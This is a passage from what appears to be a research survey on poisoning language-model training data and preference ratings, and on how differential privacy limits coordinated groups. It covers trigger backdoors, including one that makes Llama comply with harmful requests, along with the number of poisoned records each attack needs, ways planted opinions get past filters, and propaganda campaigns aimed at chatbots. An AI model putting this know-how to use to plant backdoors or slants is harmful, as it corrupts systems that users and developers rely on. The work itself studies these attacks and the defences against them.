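Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other triggered behaviours. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters switched from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. But clean text did little to weaken the attacks while the models were learning them, probably because almost none of it contained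 the trigger.

These experiments did not use differential privacy (DP). The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or about 410 of VaultGemma's privacy units. For a group that large, the group privacy guarantee is too weak to rule out the attack, though the noise added during DP training might still stop it.

### Planting preferences and beliefs in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether the effects of poisoning pretraining data survive later training. They controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks used triggers, and two of those survived fine-tuning and preference training. The fourth used no trigger and planted text that always favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as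 which of two rivers is longer. After all training stages, the models still leaned towards the planted answers on questions they had not seen before.

Graf and colleagues repeated the product test with less planted text and with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The text favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. The table shows how often the largest model preferred the promoted brand.

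| Stage | Clean model | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After fine-tuning on clean conversations | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the shift, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model (65 million parameters), but only 14% in the largest. The remaining two or three percentage points could be partly chance, since the test used only 20 new comparisons for each pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear decline with size in their larger models, so it is uncertain how much of the shift would survive in a full-sized assistant.

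A rough comparison with the backdoor experiments suggests that preferences are harder to plant than triggers. At the lowest rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model saw about 520,000 tokens of planted text, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contain. That was enough to plant a trigger reliably in a model ten times as large, but it moved a brand preference by only 11 points before fine-tuning and two points afterwards. Part of the difference may be because the backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to learn, and because Souly and colleagues measured it before any fine-tuning.

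Neither experiment controlled how much honest text opposed the planted view, but *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) did. It continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of this text that gave a false answer rather than the true one. The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the text was false, 27% to 33% when half was false, and more than 55% when at least 90% was false.

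The effect is general, and at the lower shares it is roughly proportional to the size of the dissenting group, as the argument from usefulness would suggest. If 10,000 honest users and the thousand forum members rate answers about nuclear power, the forum members supply about 9% of the ratings. By analogy with the 10% result, they would have a noticeable but modest effect. The analogy is loose because the models had already learned the true answers, whereas a disputed opinion has no true answer to learn.

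In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) also found that the share of poisoned fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. When they shifted models' general sentiment towards targets such as the United Kingdom, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about as much effect as 4,000 among 10,000.

### Slanted text that nobody aimed at a model

Governments and other institutions publish large amounts of one-sided text for human readers, and some of it ends up in training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compare this to data poisoning that requires no intent. They found that at least 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of an open training dataset, overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions,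 the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Researchers tested the effect of state-scripted articles by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, and then fine-tuning it in English. After training on 6,400 of these articles, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. If the two models did not differ, the figure would be 50%.

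Waight and colleagues also trained models on other state-controlled news about similar events and on ordinary Chinese web text. Both also made the models' answers more favourable, but by less than the scripted articles did. Without these comparisons, the experiment would have exaggerated the effect of the scripting. Of these studies, this one still comes closest to showing a general shift in political opinion, although the added training data contained no opposing articles.

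Broad slants can also affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' scores on tests of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. A slant may also spread beyond its original subject. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites earlier work in which small amounts of ideologically biased fine-tuning data shifted a model's positions across topics.

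### Ratings and user feedback

In the nuclear-power example, the group acts through ratings. Earlier work shows that poisoned preference data can change a model's behaviour either in general or only when a trigger is present. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through direct preference optimisation (DPO, a common training method unrelated to DP). *Best-of-Venom* (2024) tested a general effect, using poisoned preference data to try to make a model mention a chosen entity in a positive or negative light. This worked for 18 of 24 combinations of entity and sentiment.

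Many experiments on preference data let the attacker write both the question and the answers. Hillel and colleagues studied attackers who, like ordinary users, could only ask questions and rate the model's responses. They used simulated ratings to plant false claims in a model with seven billion parameters, without using a trigger.

With 100 poisoned ratings mixed into 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial headline 73% of the time, up from 34%. As with triggers, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings did not counteract the planted claim because they had little to do with it. Ratings from users with their own views on nuclear power would be less neutral.

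The model rarely repeated the false claims when it answered freely. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned, it went back to what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Poisoning had a much larger effect in a test on computer code. With 200 of 2,000 ratings poisoned, the model used an insecure setting in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it knows.

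If this is right, opinions may be easier to shift than facts. An assistant that gives balanced answers can already produce the arguments for nuclear power, so training only has to make it use them more often. But the result also depends on the training method. With DPO, planting a fictional animal raised how often the model chose the false answer by only about 11%, while the main method raised it from 5% to as much as 65%.

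### A language-model backdoor under DP-SGD

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in the language model Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned a small set of added parameters to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. In the poisoned records, they inserted a short, meaningless trigger word at a random place and assigned the attacker's label. The table shows how often the trigger worked, averaged over five runs.

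| Poisoned records (of 67,349) | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Without privacy, 67 records were enough for almost complete success, but with DP-SGD even 673 were too few, so the critical mass rose more than tenfold. DP-SGD did not stop the group of 3,367. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was about 96% without privacy, 94% at ε = 8, and 88% to 90% at ε = 1.

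Waheed and colleagues connect this pattern with the group-privacy bound on poisoning, which also weakens as the group grows. But the bound can't explain how strong the protection was. At ε = 8, it allows a single record to divide the attacker's cost by 100, yet training at that level almost completely blocked the effect of 67 records. The much greater noise needed for ε = 1 made little further difference, which suggests that clipping provided much of the protection. Waheed and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes DP-SGD's effect on poisoning to clipping alone.

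A thousand users in a million are the same share as the 67 records, but their number lies between 673 and 3,367, so it isn't obvious which row applies to them. Noise at a given ε hides roughly the same number of records whatever the size of the dataset, so the number is the better guide to the effect of noise. The share matters more for how strongly honest data can counteract the group's influence.

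This was also a triggered attack on a model that only assigned labels. Companies can train assistants with DP, and *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) develops methods for this. But nobody appears to have published a test of whether coordinated contributors can shift a language model's values under DP without using a trigger.

### Does DP-SGD suppress rare triggers more than broad slants?

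DP-SGD may do less to stop such a shift than to limit the effect of a few unusual records. A few records need long gradients to change the model much, and clipping shortens those gradients. A mild slant spread over many ordinary records doesn't need long gradients, so private training may barely weaken it.

Two hypothetical groups would have equal influence in ordinary training. The first has ten members with very unusual records. Their gradients have length 10C, where C is the clipping bound, and all point towards the group's goal. The second has a thousand members with ordinary records. Their gradients are no longer than C, and each has a component of only 0.1C towards the group's goal. If all its members took part in a step, either group would add 100C towards its goal.

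Clipping cuts the first group's contribution to 10C and leaves the second's at 100C. With the settings in Abadi and colleagues' example, each record takes part in about 100 steps, and the total noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 400C. Over those steps, the first group contributes a total of 1,000C, or 2.5 standard deviations, and the second contributes 10,000C, or 25 standard deviations.

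The noise is the same for both groups, so the difference between them comes from clipping. The noise only determines how large a group's combined contribution to the gradient must be to stand out. A thousand of the unusual records would also stand out, but they would no longer be rare. The hypothesis therefore combines two claims, that DP-SGD suppresses small groups more than large ones and that it suppresses unusual records more than ordinary ones.

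Waheed and colleagues' results support the first claim. Their trigger word was equally unusual in every experiment, but DP-SGD kept it from working only when few records contained it. Earlier findings support the second claim. Jagielski and colleagues found that clipping almost disabled ordinary backdoors even without noise. In Razmi and colleagues' experiments, models usually learned triggered images before normal ones, but private training reversed that order.

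Solanki and colleagues mention lower accuracy for minority groups, which would be consistent with both claims, since those groups have few records and may also have unusual gradients. The lower accuracy is weaker evidence about attackers, who can choose a signal that is easy to learn and repeat it exactly. However, Waheed and colleagues mention a study in which private models were more vulnerable to poisoning than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records.

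None of this evidence shows that a mild slant survives private training. Noise may hide subtle differences in tone while leaving the main patterns of the data intact. The calculation also leaves out honest users, whose records oppose a slant but hardly affect a trigger. Clipping also limits the influence of these records, so DP-SGD could reduce a slant by a smaller proportion than it reduces a backdoor, even though the slant was harder to achieve.

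A direct test would have two versions, each with the same number of coordinated contributors. In one, they would reward praise for nuclear power only after an odd phrase, and in the other, whenever the subject came up. Honest users with mixed views would supply the other ratings. Researchers would train models at several values of ε and ask them many differently worded questions. They would have to compare each model with one trained at the same ε without the coordinated ratings, because privacy noise alone can change a model's answers.

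### Preference learning that is private and robust

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) studies privacy and bad ratings together, for both DPO and methods that first learn to predict people's ratings. The private information is the label that records which of two answers a person preferred. Randomised response protects these labels by flipping some of them (27% at ε = 1), and a variant of DPO then corrects for the known flip rate.

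The paper's experiments used 1,697 synthetic preferences about finance and also corrupted some of the labels, always by flipping a randomly chosen subset. This represents careless raters better than a coordinated campaign. If 0.1% of a company's ratings are wrong at random, only about 0.1% of its ratings on nuclear power will be wrong. But if nuclear power accounts for 1% of the data and the same number of bad ratings all concern it, they make up about a tenth of the ratings on that subject. A method can therefore perform well against random errors and still fail to stop a campaign.

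If users' own devices flip the labels, group members can gain influence by skipping that step, as in the local surveys. At ε = 1, the correction for flipping would give them about 2.2 times the influence of honest users. They gain no such advantage if the company collects the true labels and flips them itself.

### Telling a campaign from sincere opinion

Defences that look for unusual text work well against triggers. Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, which deletes words that a language model rates as unlikely in context. It removed the trigger every time and kept the attack's success rate near 8%, whether 6 or 3,367 records were poisoned. But a review that praises nuclear power in ordinary words has no unusual words for ONION to delete.

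Graf and colleagues found a similar difference when a language model rewrote web pages before training, as some developers do to improve their data. Rewriting removed the less natural kinds of poison, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands. Ordinary quality filters did not single out the planted comments either, passing 5.5% of the extracted pages with planted comments and 7.2% of those with real ones.

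Filtering out inattentive raters has a related weakness. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and trains only on the most attentive 80%. In tests with simulated users, this raised the model's average quality score by more than 10%. But people who follow a plan carefully are attentive, so such a filter might keep the forum group and remove some honest users who click at random.

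*RE-PO* (2025) gives less weight to raters it classifies as unreliable. On real preferences from 227 people, it classified most as reliable and largely discounted the ratings of a sizeable minority. This raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a standard test from 39% to 44%. But the people in that dataset had real differences of opinion, so some of the discounted raters may have been sincere but had unusual preferences.

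The source of a text doesn't always show whether it is part of a campaign either. Only 12% of the web documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other sites, and someone who reposts an official article may agree with it.

The thousand forum members may also believe everything they submit, in which case the campaign changes only who takes part. Suppose supporters and opponents of nuclear power normally rate one answer in ten, and the campaign persuades the forum's supporters to rate every answer they see. Each rating is honest, but those members now count ten times as much as other users. User-level clipping can limit how much each of them contributes, but it can't correct for the opponents who never rated anything. A company that wants its assistant to reflect all its users would have to estimate their views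 another way, such as by surveying a random sample.

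## Deployed private systems and recorded manipulation campaigns

Google has published privacy guarantees for VaultGemma, a language model anyone can download, and for the language models behind Gboard, its phone keyboard. At the published values of ε and δ, the group-privacy formula puts almost no limit on how much a group of more than a dozen could influence these models. The best-known attempts to steer real systems through mass contributions, such as false spam reports and propaganda websites, targeted other systems.

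### VaultGemma and the 250 documents

VaultGemma was trained on 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. The *VaultGemma* paper reports 100,000 training steps with about 518,000 sequences each, so each sequence was used about four times on average. The model performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

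At ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the differential privacy bound allows ten coordinated sequences to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 485 million and add another 0.8 percentage points. It places no limit on the effect of thirteen or more sequences, including 250 or 10,000.

The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment would fill about 410 sequences, and they would touch more than that because a document usually starts partway through one sequence and ends in another. A group posting shorter documents would still exceed the bound. If 250 people each posted a 50-token comment, the comments would normally end up in 250 different sequences, next to other people's text. Even if the comments were all placed together, they would take up thirteen sequences.

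The bound is too weak to rule out an attack, but that doesn't show an attack would succeed. It helps to compare the largest push a group could give the model in one direction with the total noise in that direction. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.61, so after 100,000 steps the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 194C, where C is the clipping bound.

| Coordinated sequences | Largest total push | Push in standard deviations of the noise |
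|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41C | 0.2 |
| 250 | 1,020C | 5 |
| 410 | 1,670C | 9 |
| 10,000 | 40,800C | 210 |

The noise would hide the effect of ten sequences, although the formula allows them to change an outcome's probability by a factor of 485 million. Tighter accounting would therefore help most with groups of this size. A privacy analysis that counts how many of the ten share a batch, like Ganesh's for DP-SGD, could prove a much stronger guarantee.

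The noise alone would not hide 410 sequences if their gradients all had the full length that clipping allows and pointed the same way. If only a tenth of each gradient pushed the model towards the attackers' goal, their combined effect would be smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. Only an experiment could therefore show whether the 250-document attack works on VaultGemma.

In a related test, the team gave the model the openings of about a million training passages and checked whether it would continue them word for word. They found no memorised passages, while every non-private Gemma model had some. This suggests that single sequences leave little trace, but the team looked for copied text, not for opinions that many sequences share.

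### Gboard's guarantee for each phone

Gboard uses small language models to suggest the next word and rank corrections. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models, trained on what people type in different languages and countries. The unit of privacy is one phone and all its data. In each round, the server combined updates from about 6,500 phones, and each phone could take part in two to eight rounds, depending on the model. Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard also uses models trained with DP, according to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025).

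Google trained a newer English model in 2026 with a different system, described in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the new model's guarantee with the strongest and weakest guarantees from 2023, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Model | Phones | Most rounds per phone | ρ | ε | Group for which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
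| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 0.83 million | 8 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 3 phones |
| English (US), 2023 | 15 million | 2 | 0.25 | 4.49 | 7 phones |
| English, 2026 | 11.8 million | 3 | 0.232 | about 4.3 | 7 phones |

The last ε is calculated from ρ, and the phone counts for 2023 are estimates. For groups of 10, 250 and 10,000 phones, the generic bound gives no meaningful guarantee for any of the three models.

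The ρ column uses a variant of the definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits bell-curve noise. One phone can shift the result of training by at most √(2ρ) standard deviations of the noise, and k phones by at most k times as much. For the 2026 model, the limit is 0.68 standard deviations per phone.

This gives tighter limits for very small groups. If honest training has a 1% chance of producing a certain kind of model, one phone can raise that chance to at most 5%, whereas the formula with ε would allow 74%. Three phones can raise it to at most 39%. With ten phones, however, the shift can reach 6.8 standard deviations, enough to make the outcome almost certain. The limit is 170 standard deviations for 250 phones and 6,800 for 10,000 phones.

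These limits assume that the whole group takes part in the same rounds. With 11.8 million phones and 6,500 per round, it takes about 1,800 rounds for every phone to take part once, so ten phones would nearly always be in different rounds. Privacy accounting that allowed for this could prove more about a group of ten, but not much about a group of 10,000. On average, 10,000 phones would supply 5.5 of the 6,500 updates in every round. The noise in one round is roughly as large as five full-length updates, and the group could keep pushing the model in the same direction for 5,000 rounds.

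The coordinated contributors' phones would still be less than 0.1% of the total. A slogan they typed after "nuclear power" would therefore compete with millions of other people's sentences, unlike one typed after an invented name.

### What changed in 2026

In a live experiment with 3.5 million phones in each arm, Daly and colleagues compared the new kind of English model with the one then in use. People typed about equally fast with both, but ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, a threefold improvement in privacy for a single phone. The gain is smaller for groups because the shift grows with k√ρ, where k is the group's size. With the new model, a group about 1.7 times as large gets the same protection as under the old one.

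The new system may matter more for steering because of where the training happens. Under the old one, phones computed their own updates. In Xu and colleagues' published algorithm, the phone also clips its update, and a timer on the phone limits how often it takes part. They say the guarantee covers "well-behaved clients", those that follow the rules. Phones that break the rules don't weaken anyone else's privacy. But a phone with altered software could send an update above the clipping limit or take part more often unless something else stopped it, so the group limits above don't apply to it. For two of the models, secure aggregation also kept the server from inspecting individual updates.

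Phones now upload encrypted training data instead. Training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, sealed-off parts of a computer whose contents the operator can't read. Outsiders can inspect the program that runs there. That program does the clipping and schedules the rounds, so an attacker who controls a phone can choose only the data it uploads. This moves Gboard from the federated setting towards the central one.

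The new schedule also spreads participation more evenly across phones. The old server favoured phones that were often charging and on Wi-Fi, and only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones ever contributed to a Japanese model. An attacker with a rack of permanently charging phones would probably have had disproportionate influence. In the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data for a Japanese model, and all of them took part about equally often.

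As with other private fine-tuning, pretraining remains a gap. Xu and colleagues started their models on public web text, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### False reports to Gmail

Spammers have tried for years to manipulate a learned system through its users' feedback. Gmail lets people report that a message in their spam folder is legitimate, and its filter learns from these reports. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported massive amounts of their own spam as legitimate. Spammers made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

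Bursztein gives no figures for how many accounts or reports were involved, or for how much spam got through as a result. Attackers kept repeating the method, which is weak evidence that it sometimes worked.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, so that a small group of users or internet addresses can't supply a large part of the training data. User-level clipping in private training serves a similar purpose, but Bursztein's version adds no noise. He also recommends running the new filter and the old one on the same mail to look for unexpected differences, and requiring every new filter to pass a fixed test on known spam and normal messages. Because these checks measure a campaign's effect on the filter, they could catch a large group whose members each stayed within the limit.

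In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores. This is similar to the case of the thousand forum members, except that the 4chan users were trying to change an app's ranking rather than the opinions in a language model's output.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish claims favourable to the Russian government. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The article reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, concluded that the network's main goal was to influence chatbots and that many of its articles had entered their training data.

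NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Ridl, a Russia analysis website, reports that 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda sites.

Researchers soon disputed this. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The paper's own test, run from Manchester and Bern in April 2025, put 13 questions to four chatbots several times each. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

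Almost all of those citations came in answers about very specific claims that no major news outlet had covered. The study therefore attributes them to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, rather than to deliberate manipulation. But both can be involved, because a campaign has the best chance of being cited on topics no one else has written about, and its organisers can choose such topics or invent them. For the same reason, a collective in Hardt and colleagues' theory needs few members when its signal is rare in everyone else's data.

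### Later tests disagree

Tests in 2026 produced an even wider range of results. In July, the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article on the study, reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them. One answer, from a model by the French company Mistral, confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source.

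The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites, tested two models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

The largest of these tests suggests the opposite. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then put them to five leading models.

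| Test | Answers | Subject of the questions | Answers that repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | False claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 416 | Claims linked to the Pravda network | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims by one sanctioned organisation | about 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | about 70% |
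| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | nearly 90,000 | Russian propaganda themes | under 10% |

The answer count in the last row also includes answers to ordinary news questions, for which the share was lower still. The choice of questions probably explains much of the spread in results, since GDI looked for gaps in coverage while Greene and Shapiro sampled broadly. The tests also used different models and counted different things, as a "contested" claim is not necessarily false. The broad sample is the better guide for an ordinary user, but GDI's result may be more relevant to someone planning a campaign on an obscure subject.

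### Search results or training data?

Even a high figure in these tests wouldn't show that anyone had steered a model through its training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat a page published yesterday. DP limits only how training data can affect a model's parameters, so a perfectly private model could still retrieve and summarise a Pravda article.

The best evidence that web search matters comes from Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited research centre, collected 18,263 answers from four web-searching assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian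 state media and institutions.

The share didn't rise as the election approached, and Russian-language answers about Sweden's election showed a similar pattern. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how the assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign. The assistants' answers were generally factual but rarely identified these sources as state-linked.

The evidence of an effect through training is stronger for state media than for the Pravda network. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated news. The models completed the phrases correctly between 3% and 10% of the time, which suggests they had seen such text in training. In a separate test, nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same political questions about China, without being told why. They rated the Chinese answer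 as more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases.

That difference could have other causes, since uncensored writing in Chinese may also be kinder to China than writing in English. Waight and colleagues therefore looked at 37 countries where most speakers of the country's main language live. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government in that language. This is a correlation, so they use their studies together, including the training experiment described earlier, to argue that state media are the cause.

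They believe that the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. If they are right, the clearest known shift in the opinions of deployed models came from many outlets repeating the same message to human readers for years. An organised group could try this on purpose, but would need to publish a lot of text or choose a subject few others write about.

### Were any of the targets private?

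None of these accounts describes its target as trained with DP. Bursztein mentions DP only as a defence against people trying to copy a model or find out whose data it learned from. In 2025, Google described VaultGemma as the largest open-weight model trained with DP from the start. It had one billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots.

No recorded campaign shows a group steering a deployed private model, or DP stopping a group that tried. This is weak evidence about how hard such steering would be, because a keyboard's word suggestions are a less attractive target than a spam filter or a popular chatbot, and Google's papers on VaultGemma and Gboard don't test the models against coordinated contributors.

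A successful campaign might also go unnoticed. Google can't read the data that phones upload to Gboard's new system, so its staff couldn't see if a thousand uploads contained the same slogan. But they could still run Bursztein's comparison of the old model and the new one, because it uses only the models' suggestions.
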